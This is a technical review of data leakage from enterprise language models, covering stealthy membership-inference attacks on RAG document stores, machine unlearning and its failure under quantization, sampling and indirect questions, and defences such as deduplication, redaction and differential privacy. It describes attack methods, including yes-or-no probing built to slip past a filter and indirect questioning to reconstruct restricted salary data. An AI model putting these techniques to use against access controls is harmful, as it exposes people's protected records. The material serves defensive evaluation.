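It is much easier to tell whether a document is in the collection that a RAG system searches than whether it was in the training data, because the system copies the document's text into the context. A crude attack asks the assistant whether a passage appears in its context, but a filter can easily spot that question. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that uses ordinary-looking questions instead.

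The attacker starts with a copy of the document and has one language model write a short description of it and 30 yes-or-no questions about its details. A second model, which can see the document, supplies the correct answers. The attacker then puts the description in front of each question, so that the search will find the document if it is there, and sends all 30 to the target system. For a paper on sensors for ball-shaped robots, one question asked whether such robots typically have a sealed outer shell. The score is

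score = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" answers) / 30

where λ sets the penalty for each "I don't know".

Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on four models with three collections of scientific and medical documents. Its AUC ranged from 0.927 to 0.995, and at a 1% false positive rate it identified between 26% and 91% of the documents in the store. The attack cost less than two cents per document, and a commercial filter flagged only 5% of the questions.

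However, a model can answer correctly even when the document is not in the store. In one case, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 23 of the 30 questions about such a document without any retrieved passages. Guessing would have given about 15. Naseh and colleagues suspect that Llama was trained on one of the three collections or on something like it, and the attack was weakest with that model and collection. Similar documents in the store can also supply the answers.

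*E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) made guessing harder by turning each document into an exam on its exact numbers, names and definitions. The exam had 28 questions by default, including fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A weighted score of at least 62.2 out of 100 counted as evidence that the document was in the store. On collections with the same names as those in the earlier study, the attack classified at least 97.7% of documents correctly with every model. It identified 82 to 99.8% of the stored documents at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

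Guan and colleagues kept the non-members out of the store, so any correct answers about them came from the model's memory, from related documents or from luck. The low error rates show that these sources seldom produced a passing mark for public scientific papers. Error rates may be higher for a model that a company has fine-tuned on the files in its store. Such a model might pass an exam on the pay policy's exact figures even after somebody deleted the policy from the store.

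Both attacks also assume that the attacker's questions can retrieve any document. If Bob asks the questions and the permission check works, the pay policy never reaches the context. A high mark would then suggest that the model answered from its weights or from permitted documents that repeat the policy's contents, so exams like these can also help measure access control.

### Telling the weights from the store

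The obvious way to find out where an answer came from is to ask again with retrieval switched off. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SMA*, use this comparison to try to label content as pre-trained, retrieved or unseen. They send the system many versions of a query with some words altered, for example by swapping letters for similar-looking characters. They score each response by its length and its similarity to the query, then use regression to estimate how much each word of the query affected the responses. They do this with retrieval on and again with it off.

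If a word's effect is above a set level, the method attributes it to pre-training. The reasoning is that small changes to the wording disturb a model working from memory more than they disturb a search. For the remaining words, the method compares the two conditions. If switching retrieval on or off changes a word's effect by more than 0.1, the method labels it as retrieved, and otherwise as unseen. (The paper prints the upper and lower limits the wrong way round, so that no word could count as unseen.)

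The results are difficult to interpret. Sun and colleagues report accuracies of 0.53 to 0.92 across three open models and two document collections. But "accuracy" here means how similar the text that the method attributes to retrieval is to the passages the system retrieved, not the share of correct labels. To compare their method with older attacks, they used WikiMIA and a newer set built in the same way, both of which split members from non-members by date. A word can also affect an answer strongly just because it is central to the question, so a large effect is weak evidence that the model trained on anything in particular.

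The method also needs someone who can switch retrieval off. Bob's company can do that, but Bob probably can't, and neither can a publisher testing another firm's product. Even the company wouldn't get a clean comparison, because retrieved passages affect how well a model recalls what it learned. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, Llama answered questions about documents absent from the store better with no passages than with irrelevant ones. The company could get a fairer comparison by leaving retrieval on and removing only the pay policy from the store.

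The three labels don't cover the case of Bob's company, where the pay policy is in both the store and the weights. When a manager asks about pay, a method that must choose one source could correctly label the answer as retrieved, but the model could still give Bob the same figures from memory.

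## Can a document be removed from a model after training?

Suppose Bob's company fine-tuned its model on the pay policy when all staff could read it, and human resources has since restricted access. Once an administrator edits the ACL, Bob's next search leaves out the policy. If the company withdraws the policy altogether, deleting it from the document store is nearly as quick. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) tested 270 deletions across five systems that store embeddings. After waits of two to five seconds for the three cloud services, no deleted record appeared in the top 40 results for a query where it had previously ranked first.

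Mukkuzhi and colleagues argue that such a deletion is still incomplete, because it changed the average content of the top five results more than deleting a similar record did. That comparison is weak because the similar record was never among the top results, so deleting it left no gap for another passage to fill. The effect also persisted after they rebuilt the whole index, which should erase any trace of the deleted record. The experiment does show that someone comparing results from before and after a deletion can sometimes notice it (61.1% of the time with five queries).

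Neither the ACL edit nor the deletion touches the model's weights, so the model can still give Bob any pay range it memorized.

### A model that never saw the document

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The data to remove is the forget set, and the data to leave intact is the retain set. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, write the goal as

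M_unlearned(y | x) ≈ M_retrained(y | x)

for every prompt x and continuation y in the original training data. M_retrained is a model trained from the beginning on the retain set alone.

Training that second model would solve the problem, but *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) reports that this often takes weeks or months of GPU time for a large model. Bob's company may have a faster option. If the policy entered the model only through the company's own fine-tuning, engineers can go back to the vendor's model and repeat the fine-tuning without the policy. They would need the old training files and would have to repeat every later round as well. If they trained the policy into a separate adapter, they could detach it instead. If the vendor pre-trained the model on the policy, the company can't remove it by repeating its own fine-tuning.

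Retraining removes only the text that engineers exclude from the training data, so the forget set has to include the policy's drafts and any emails or logged conversations that quote it.

### Training a model to forget

Approximate methods avoid the cost by training the existing model a little further. Most of them minimise a sum of two terms:

loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set. The retain loss is lower the closer the model stays to its old behaviour on everything else, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

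Gradient ascent is the simplest choice of forget loss. Ordinary training raises the probability of each training text, and gradient ascent lowers it again. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, write its forget loss as the average over the forget set of

log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the continuation y after the prompt x. This loss has no lower limit. A probability of one in a million can always become one in a billion, so the training keeps pushing, and it damages other knowledge that depends on the same weights. When Di Gennaro and colleagues ran gradient ascent without a retain loss on a set of news articles, the model's score fell to zero on the articles it was supposed to forget and also on those it was supposed to keep.

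Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the text becomes less likely. It borrows from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and treats the forget set as rejected answers only. Its loss is the average of

−(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)))

Here π₀ is the original model's probability, β is a setting, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(β × log(π/π₀)). With β = 1, the strength falls to about 2% of its starting value once the text has become a hundred times less likely. The damage therefore builds up more slowly, but it doesn't stop. Without a retain loss, NPO also scored zero on both groups of news articles.

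Another family of methods changes the model's internal representations, also called activations, which are the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) uses

‖a(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖a(x_retain) − a₀(x_retain)‖²

where a stands for the model's current activations at a chosen layer and a₀ for the original model's. The vector u is random, c sets its length and α is a weight. The left-hand term drives the activations for forget-set text towards the random vector, so that later layers receive noise where they used to receive the makings of an answer. The right-hand term holds the activations for retained text where they were.

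### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers mostly test these methods on two benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE. TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them in pre-training. The tests compare the model's answers with the true ones, measure the probability it assigns to the true answer, and check whether that probability is higher than for altered versions of the answer. Questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts measure how much useful knowledge the model has lost.

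MUSE uses real text, from BBC News articles and the Harry Potter books. For verbatim memorization, testers give the model the start of a passage and score how much its continuation overlaps with the original. For knowledge, they ask questions about the text and score the overlap with the correct answer. They also run a membership inference attack and compare its AUC with the AUC for a retrained model:

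privacy leakage = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

Zero is the ideal. Other parts of the benchmark cover retained knowledge, large forget sets and repeated requests.

On the memorization and knowledge tests, a model that has had documents removed should score about the same as a model retrained without them, not zero. In Di Gennaro and colleagues' runs on the news articles, the original model scored 66.45 out of 100 on questions about the forget set. The retrained model scored 32.55, because a model that never read an article can still guess some of the words in an answer. A model that scores far below that isn't behaving as if it had never seen the articles, and an attacker may be able to infer from its unusual failures what somebody tried to remove. Fang and colleagues note that gradient ascent can even make membership inference easier.

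Scores based on shared wording can also miss a correct answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who is held in Azkaban prison. The reference answer is "magical criminals", and a model that replied with a phrase about witches and wizards who had committed crimes would score about 0.12 out of 1. An engineer who looked only at the score would conclude that the model had forgotten the answer.

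Even when a low score on direct questions is accurate, the model may have lost the knowledge, it may have stopped expressing it, or the training may have damaged its abilities in general (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*). Llama 3.1 405B had only stopped expressing the text of the books that fine-tuning brought back. For Bob's company, suppression would be enough if it held up against everything Bob could try and everything the engineers later did to the model. Researchers therefore run stress tests, in which they slightly change the model or the questions and check whether the answers return.

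### What rounding does to a forgotten document

The most awkward stress test is one that companies run on themselves to save money. Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, typically from 16 to 8 or 4, so that the model needs less memory. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give the rule for rounding a block of weights to N bits:

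Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

With 4 bits the divisor is 7. If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, the step Δ is 0.1, and every weight in the block is rounded to a multiple of 0.1. Suppose unlearning has moved one weight from 0.32 to 0.29. Both values round to 0.3, so the quantized model has the same weight as it would without unlearning. Unlearning would have had to move the weight below 0.25 for the change to remain after quantization. With 8 bits the divisor is 127 and the step is about 0.0055, so the two values stay distinct.

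Unlearning usually makes much smaller changes than that, because its learning rates are low and the retain loss penalises large departures from the original model. Mishra and Mehreen measured the changes in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after gradient ascent with a retain loss. About 83% of the weights hadn't changed, and the average change was 0.00003, while the 4-bit quantization step was about 0.27. More than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as in the original model. Quantizers that work on small blocks of weights use finer steps, but even a step of 0.1 would be over 3,000 times the average change.

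Quantization can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that models unlearned on the MUSE news articles kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of them at full precision, and about 54% after 4-bit quantization. The average includes gradient ascent alone, which scored zero before and after quantization because it had wrecked the model. Four combinations with a retain loss scored 27 to 46 on questions about the forgotten articles before quantization and 50 to 54 afterwards. Their scores on the retained articles also rose, which is consistent with quantization mostly undoing the unlearning, including its side effects.

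Quantizing an unlearned model can also bring back verbatim text. Di Gennaro and colleagues unlearned the Harry Potter books with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. The verbatim score was 0 at full precision and 71.27 at 4 bits. A company that tested only the full-precision model before deploying the 4-bit version would have missed that the deployed model could still reproduce much of the text.

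Wang and colleagues add that an unlearned model forgets only within a small region around its exact weights, and that rounding moves it outside that region. When they plotted the forget and retain losses at increasing distances from those weights, the forget loss changed far more steeply. To keep rounding from undoing the forgetting, they imitate rounding during unlearning, on the weights most sensitive to it, and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. With NPO and one kind of retain loss, this lowered the 4-bit score on the forgotten articles from 53.7 to 29.3, but it also lowered the score on the retained articles from 48.8 to 31.6.

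### Forgetting, usefulness and 4-bit deployment

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven established methods and one of their own on TOFU, using Llama 3 8B. To pass, a method had to bring accuracy on the forget set down to 0.05 or less, keep it there after 4-bit rounding, and keep accuracy on the retain set at 0.50 or more. The table gives results from one run of each method. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and SalUn changes only the weights that most influence the forget set.

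| Method | Forget set, full precision | Forget set, 4 bits | Retain set, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.028 | 0.262 | 0.521 |
| GradDiff | 0.008 | 0.151 | 0.510 |
| SalUn | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.541 |
| DurableUn-SAF | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

Khan and Sohel conclude that no tested method met all three conditions. GradDiff produced the best forgetting at full precision, but the model's accuracy on the forget set rose nearly nineteenfold after rounding. Their own method, DurableUn-SAF, adds a simulated 4-bit version of the model to the forget loss. It passed the durability test in all three runs, but the resulting model answered almost nothing correctly about the authors it was supposed to remember. When they varied the strength of the added term, the model went from leaking slightly too much to losing nearly all its retained knowledge, with no usable setting in between.

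The conclusion is a little too strong for the paper's data. SalUn missed the 4-bit limit in the table by 0.001. With the settings its inventors published, it passed the durability test in one run out of three, and its accuracy on the retain set averaged 0.581, with so little variation that the successful run must also have met the third condition. A fairer conclusion would be that no method met all three conditions reliably.

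The experiment also tests a particular setup, in which the unlearning is stored in an adapter on top of a 4-bit model and the adapter is rounded. When Khan and Sohel merged the adapter into the model and rounded the result to 4 bits, the forgotten answers did not return. They describe 8-bit rounding as harmless because forget-set accuracy fell to exactly zero for every method. That includes methods that had forgotten nothing at full precision, so the result may come more from how they simulated 8-bit rounding than from any real safety. Bob's company would have to test the exact version of the model it deploys.

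### Does a little training bring the text back?

Fine-tuning on other material can re-expose text that a model had stopped producing, so a relearning test is an obvious next step. Testers briefly train the unlearned model on a small sample related to the forget set, then ask about parts of the forget set that the sample left out. If they train it on the first page of the pay policy and it then gives the salary bands from the third page, unlearning probably never removed the bands from the weights.

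The result means little without a control, because any model that has just read the first page will guess better about the third, and a capable one may infer a plausible band from the job titles. The testers should give the same brief training to a model that never saw the policy and compare the two. Only the unlearned model's advantage over this control is evidence of leftover memory. If the training sample contains the answers, both models will learn them and the test can't separate memory from new learning.

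Chen and colleagues, whose framework covers models that read images as well as text, also use relearning and quantization to test the metrics themselves. They built models with known exposure to the target facts and checked thirteen metrics on them. A statistical comparison with a model that had never learned the facts best distinguished exposed from unexposed models, but it did less well on whether its results held up after relearning and quantization. BLEU, a simple measure of overlapping phrases, had the highest combined score. An engineer could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model depending on the metric.

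### Asking again, and asking indirectly

Bob can ask the same question repeatedly, even though he can't round the weights or retrain the model. A test that uses greedy decoding misses answers that repeated sampling can reveal. If unlearning lowered the chance that the model gives the correct pay range from 90% to 5% per attempt, Bob would still have a 64% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 attempts.

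Qian and colleagues tested two attacks, repeated sampling and quantization, on models unlearned with six methods. They took the questions that each model had stopped answering correctly and measured the share it answered correctly under attack. The table gives these recovery rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The PALU method makes the model uncertain about the opening tokens of a forgotten answer.

| Method | Sampling, direct questions | Sampling, multi-step questions | Quantization, direct questions | Quantization, multi-step questions |
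|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4% | 56.3% | 85.7% | 88.5% |
| NPO | 49.2% | 59.1% | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| RMU | 73.5% | 76.3% | 59.2% | 76.3% |
| PALU | 4.0% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 12.9% |

The recovery rate isn't adjusted for lucky guesses. A model that answers a question about a continent several times will sometimes be right by chance, so the sampling figures are probably somewhat too high. PALU looks much safer than the others, but it halved the model's score on a test of general reasoning. Its resistance also didn't carry over to another model, Qwen3-14B, where sampling recovered 51.8% of the direct answers.

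Multi-step questions draw on a fact without asking for it directly. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, the fact to forget is that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question is on which continent he held citizenship. Bob could do the same by asking whether a senior analyst earns enough to qualify for a benefit with a published salary threshold. A few such questions with different thresholds would narrow down the pay range.

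To compare question types, Qian and colleagues computed

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

for direct questions and six logical forms. One method subtracts from the weights the change that fine-tuning on the unwanted facts would make. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 63.5% on questions that follow a chain of facts, but only 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Gradient ascent scored 72.0% on direct questions and 33.3% on those that a model can answer by ruling out alternatives. Some methods even made a model more accurate on certain forms than it had been before unlearning. Earlier benchmarks used mostly direct questions and simple chains, so they would have missed much of this.

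However, a correct answer to an indirect question doesn't always mean that unlearning failed. A retrained model could also deduce some deleted facts from the facts left in its training data, just as Bob could work out a salary from a budget and staff list he is permitted to see. The retrained model is therefore again the right comparison. Qian and colleagues tested facts rather than verbatim passages, so their rates may not apply to the wording of a whole policy.

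### Two methods that survive rounding

Two methods from 2026 did much better under quantization. Di Gennaro and colleagues' own method, MASC (margin self-correction), compares each token of the forgotten text with the most likely alternatives, usually the top ten. If the forgotten token still dominates them, training lowers its score and raises theirs; otherwise, it leaves the token alone. Training stops once few enough forgotten tokens dominate, which took 1 to 2.5 minutes on a single GPU in each benchmark.

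The stopping condition comes with a mathematical bound. If the forgotten token's share of the probability, counted among itself and its rivals, is at most ρ for all but a fraction α of a passage's T tokens, then

P(the model reproduces the passage exactly) ≤ ρ^⌈(1 − α)T⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With the settings for TOFU, ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.475, a 50-token passage could still have a probability of 0.7²⁷, or about one in 15,000. A script would need some 35,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting it. The stricter settings for the Harry Potter books, 0.5 and 0.1, give a limit of about three in 100 trillion. But MASC checks the condition on average over 8 to 16 passages, so an individual passage can exceed the limit. The bound also says nothing about paraphrase, as Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge.

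KUDA, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, first looks for the layers that store facts. It disturbs the model's input until the model gets an answer wrong, then restores one component at a time to find out which of them brings the answer back. It then trains some of these layers so that their representations of the forget set move away from where they were. To protect other knowledge, it filters each update ΔW so that, for typical retained inputs x,

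x(W + ΔW) ≈ xW

In other words, the layer's output for retained text should barely change.

The table shows scores on MUSE questions for both methods. The scores for the original and retrained models come from Di Gennaro and colleagues. Fang and colleagues measured slightly different scores for those two models.

| Text | Model | Forget set, full precision | Forget set, 4 bits | Retain set, full precision |
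|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Original | 66.45 | 54.32 | 54.90 |
| News | Retrained | 32.55 | 35.35 | 55.31 |
| News | MASC | 19.37 | 28.80 | 23.14 |
| News | KUDA | 0.26 | 0.39 | 53.08 |
| Books | Original | 47.12 | 38.13 | 69.13 |
| Books | Retrained | 30.29 | 24.41 | 68.74 |
| Books | MASC | 30.90 | 25.48 | 65.30 |
| Books | KUDA | 26.73 | 16.73 | 61.97 |

Both methods kept the 4-bit scores on the forget set near or below those of the retrained model. On the books, MASC came very close to the retrained model in every column, the best result here. On the news articles, it lost more than half of the knowledge it was meant to keep. KUDA kept nearly all of that knowledge, but its score of 0.26 on the forgotten articles is far below what a model that never read them would get. Fang and colleagues count any score below the retrained model's as complete forgetting, but by their own definition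 of the goal, a score this low is a mismatch. It suggests that KUDA stops the model from giving even answers it could have guessed.

KUDA and MASC have passed different tests. Fang and colleagues also tried a membership inference attack on KUDA, and a prompt attack that repeats a question's key words and tells the model to focus on them. KUDA's accuracy under the prompt attack stayed below the retrained model's, but the same attack recovered a good deal from a model treated with RMU. Fang and colleagues did not test relearning or repeated sampling. Di Gennaro and colleagues used only quantization from these stress tests on MASC, and they say their privacy measurements don't show good guarantees. On TOFU, a statistical test easily distinguished the MASC model from a retrained one (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷).

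An unlearned model may also replace a fact with a falsehood. When asked how a woman in the news had died, the MASC model gave a wrong cause of death. If Bob's company unlearned the pay policy in this way, Bob might get an incorrect pay range, stated confidently. The real range would stay secret, but acting on the wrong one could cause problems.

### Deleting from the weights and the store together

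Many assistants also save conversations, write summaries of them and search both when answering later questions. The same information can therefore be in both the model's weights and a store that the assistant keeps adding to. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each copy can restore the other, and calls this backflow.

Suppose the company unlearns the pay policy but overlooks a saved summary that quotes it. The assistant can retrieve the summary and repeat the figures, and the next round of fine-tuning may put them back into the weights. If the company instead cleans the store but leaves the weights unchanged, the assistant can answer a question from memory and save its answer as a new note. Bob may be able to retrieve that note unless somebody labels it with the policy's ACL.

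Wang and colleagues propose synchronized deletion, which starts with the store. The system first adds the record's identifier to a blocklist that retrieval checks from then on. It then follows a graph that links each record to the summaries, reflections and other items the assistant derived from it. It deletes any item that has no other source and lowers the count of supporting records by one for the rest. Finally, the system deletes the record and its embedding and writes the operation to a tamper-evident log.

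Only then does it update the weights, so that the training doesn't draw on the text it is meant to remove. The loss is

ordinary training loss on the retain set + λT² × KL(p ‖ p_random) on the forget set

where p is the model's distribution over next tokens, p_random is that of a model with randomly set weights, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The constant T is a temperature, which smooths both distributions, and λ sets the weight of forgetting. A model with random weights has no strong preference for any token, so this training aims to make the assistant unsure, where gradient ascent tends to make it confidently wrong.

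The two formal guarantees cover only the store. Blocked records will not appear in any search that consults the blocklist, and the system will mark items derived from them as outdated or lower their source counts. For the weights, Wang and colleagues offer measurements from a medical assistant with 8 billion parameters, tested on 100 exam questions it was supposed to forget. Accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 14% for its stored memory and from 89.3% to 73.0% for the assistant overall. The AUC of a membership inference attack fell from 0.637 to 0.552, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Cleaning only the store left the AUC at 0.621, and updating only the weights left it at 0.583, so both steps contributed to the drop.

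The 73% score is hard to interpret. The assistant answered 92.5% of unseen test questions correctly, so a model that had never been trained on the 100 questions would probably have scored about as well on them. The training therefore made the assistant worse at those questions than if it had never seen them. The exam questions are also public and test general medical knowledge, so removing them is different from removing a private salary band that appears in one document.

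The guarantee for derived items allows protected content to remain in an item that has several sources. If the assistant wrote one summary from both the pay policy and the staff handbook, the summary still has a valid source after the company deletes the policy. Lowering its source count satisfies the guarantee even if the salary figures are still in the text, so the company would need to rewrite such summaries from the remaining sources. Wang and colleagues also warn that their graph may miss information that passes between several assistants. It can't include unrecorded links either, such as one between the pay policy and an email in which a manager typed the pay range by hand.

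If the company has restricted a policy but not withdrawn it, human resources still needs to read it. The company would therefore keep the policy in the store under its ACL and unlearn it only from the weights, where no ACL applies. It would then have to give every summary and saved answer derived from the policy the same restrictions, and keep all of them out of the next fine-tuning set.

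## How far do data cleaning, private training and output filters reduce leakage?

Removing a document from a trained model is unreliable, so Bob's company would do better to keep the model from memorizing the pay policy or to catch the text before it reaches him. Engineers can do this by cleaning the training data, changing how the model learns from it, or filtering the model's answers. These defences make leaks less likely, but they usually treat Bob and the head of human resources the same way.

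### Removing duplicates

Repetition strengthens memorization, so the obvious step is to delete extra copies from the training data. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an early test in which researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on web text, with and without its duplicates. The models trained without duplicates produced about a tenth as much memorized text when generating without a prompt.

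The effect can be just as large in fine-tuning. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers in a training set at different frequencies. Gemma 2 2B revealed none of them after training on one copy of each, 36% after five copies and 90% after ten. However, the Enron phone-number experiment showed that a single copy isn't always safe.

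Finding the copies is harder than deleting them, because many tools remove only exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100-token sequences into books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a small model on them. A membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.90 when the ten copies were identical and 0.59 when there was only one copy. When the researchers changed four tokens in each copy, the AUC was still 0.87. Four evenly spaced changes are enough for such a tool to miss a copy. *Merlin* (2026) summarises this line of work as showing that a near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much memorization as an exact one. At that rate, ten lightly edited drafts of the pay policy would count as about eight exact copies. Software that compares whole documents for similarity would catch many of these drafts, but the version it keeps would still contain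 the pay ranges.

Deduplication can also leak information. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker who can add files to the training data can plant near-copies of a suspected document. If the model later shows no trace of the planted text, the cleaning software probably deleted it because the real document was also in the training data. Bob can presumably save files to the company archive, so he could try this. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because leaving the duplicates in is worse.

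### Scrubbing personal details

Scrubbing software finds phone and card numbers by their format and uses a trained recogniser to find names, then replaces them all with placeholders. This works for details with a fixed format, but *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) points out that most of what businesses consider sensitive has no regular pattern.

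Suppose a strategy paper contains the sentence "We will leave the Nordic market once the Oslo lease ends." A scrubber might replace "Oslo", but the sentence would still reveal the secret plan to leave the market. *RedacBench* (2026) criticises older redaction methods for assuming that sensitive information always consists of identifiable items such as names, when a reader can often infer it from the rest of the text.

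*LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested redaction and rephrasing on 20 texts that identified a person or organisation only through context, such as a job role. A small language model, given notes on the right answer, judged whether each text still identified its subject. It judged that 95% of the original texts did, as did 95% after redaction by pattern or by name, and all of them after another model had rephrased them. The sample is tiny and the judge is weak, but the results show no sign that redaction helped.

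Scrubbing some people's details can expose other people's. When Borkar and colleagues removed certain email addresses from the training data and retrained, the new model revealed others that the old one had not.

### Leaving gaps in what the model learns

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) proposes leaving some tokens, for example one in four, out of the training loss. A skipped token still serves as context for later tokens, but the model isn't trained to predict it. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it must predict each skipped token without having memorized it, and a wrong prediction usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original. Whether a token is skipped depends on the tokens just before it, so identical copies of a passage skip the same tokens, and the model can't learn from one copy what another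 leaves out.

Skipping some tokens during training works very well against verbatim recall. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained normally reproduced most test passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures, with overlap scores above 0.95 out of 1. With 2% of tokens skipped, the scores stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) skipped more of the tokens in models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and exact recall fell to about the level for text they had not trained on. If engineers skip a quarter of the tokens, they need a third more text to train on the same number, but most benchmark scores hardly change.

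However, *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* notes that the method has no formal guarantee. If someone edits the words just before a gap, the gap can move, so the model could learn words from one draft of the pay policy that were skipped in another. And if training skips only 2% of tokens, the model will probably still be trained on the salary figures.

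### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy does give a formal guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, state the condition as

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, which involves random choices and so could produce different models from the same data. D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would give Bob the right pay range. δ is a very small allowance for failure.

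The number ε limits how much one record can change the chance of any output, by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. If a model trained without the policy would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain figure, a model trained with it at ε = 2 has at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance, plus δ. At ε = 8, the limit rises to about 0.3%, plus δ.

Private training's guarantee is relative to a model that never saw the record, so it doesn't prevent lucky guesses. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), guessing alone reproduced 32.1% of the planted secrets that were no harder to guess than one of about 550 equally likely values, and none of the 39 harder ones. A salary range may well be easy enough to guess this way.

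Developers usually get the guarantee from a method called DP-SGD. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, meaning the direction in which to change the weights to make that example more likely, and averages the gradients over a batch. DP-SGD shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise:

update = (clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(g_B) + noise) / B

Here g₁ to g_B are the gradients for the B examples in the batch. Clipping limits what one record can contribute, and the noise hides most of what remains. Software adds up the privacy loss from all the steps to get ε. The protection covers the weights, so it holds even against someone who has a copy of the model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that when a company's users can only ask the model questions, this protection is designed for a stronger attacker than the company faces.

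### One record or fifty

The guarantee's scope depends on what counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, was trained with this guarantee from the start, with ε of at most 2. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) explain that the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and that the training data could include up to seven copies of the same document, each counted separately.

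For a group of k related records, the guarantee weakens to k × ε. A short document that appears seven times in VaultGemma's data has an ε of 14, which allows its odds to rise by a factor of about 1.2 million. The pay policy could easily have 50 related records, counting drafts, yearly versions and emails that quote it. Then

k × ε = 50 × 2 = 100, and e^100 ≈ 2.7 × 10^43

A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing. It would allow the right pay range to go from practically impossible to certain. Bhatt and colleagues consider this a basic problem for company data, because an employee is usually barred from reading a whole group of related records.

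A company could define a larger unit. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies training that protects all of a person's records together, so that people with many records get the same guarantee as people with few. At Bob's company, the unit would be all of human resources' files. But the trained model would have to behave almost as if it had never seen those files, so human resources would gain very little from including them.

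Text may not leak even when the privacy bound is too weak to rule it out. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with ε = 5, then tried to extract planted details using greedy decoding and ten random samples per detail. They recovered none, even of the details with 50 copies, for which the group bound would be 250.

The evidence on VaultGemma is less reassuring. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested about a million random passages from its training data and detected no memorization. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture without the noise. Google hasn't published that mixture, so outsiders don't know how often these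 passages appeared in it. Some probably appeared far more than 50 times, which would help explain why private training worked so much better for Noor and colleagues.

### What private training costs

Noor and colleagues also measured how well their models could tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Random guessing would score about 33%. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with private fine-tuning at ε = 5, where the protected unit is one training example. The extraction figures cover all the planted details, which had 1 to 50 copies each.

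| Model | Details extracted, ordinary | Details extracted, private | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 0% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.7% | 0% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.3% | 0% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 5.4% | 0% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

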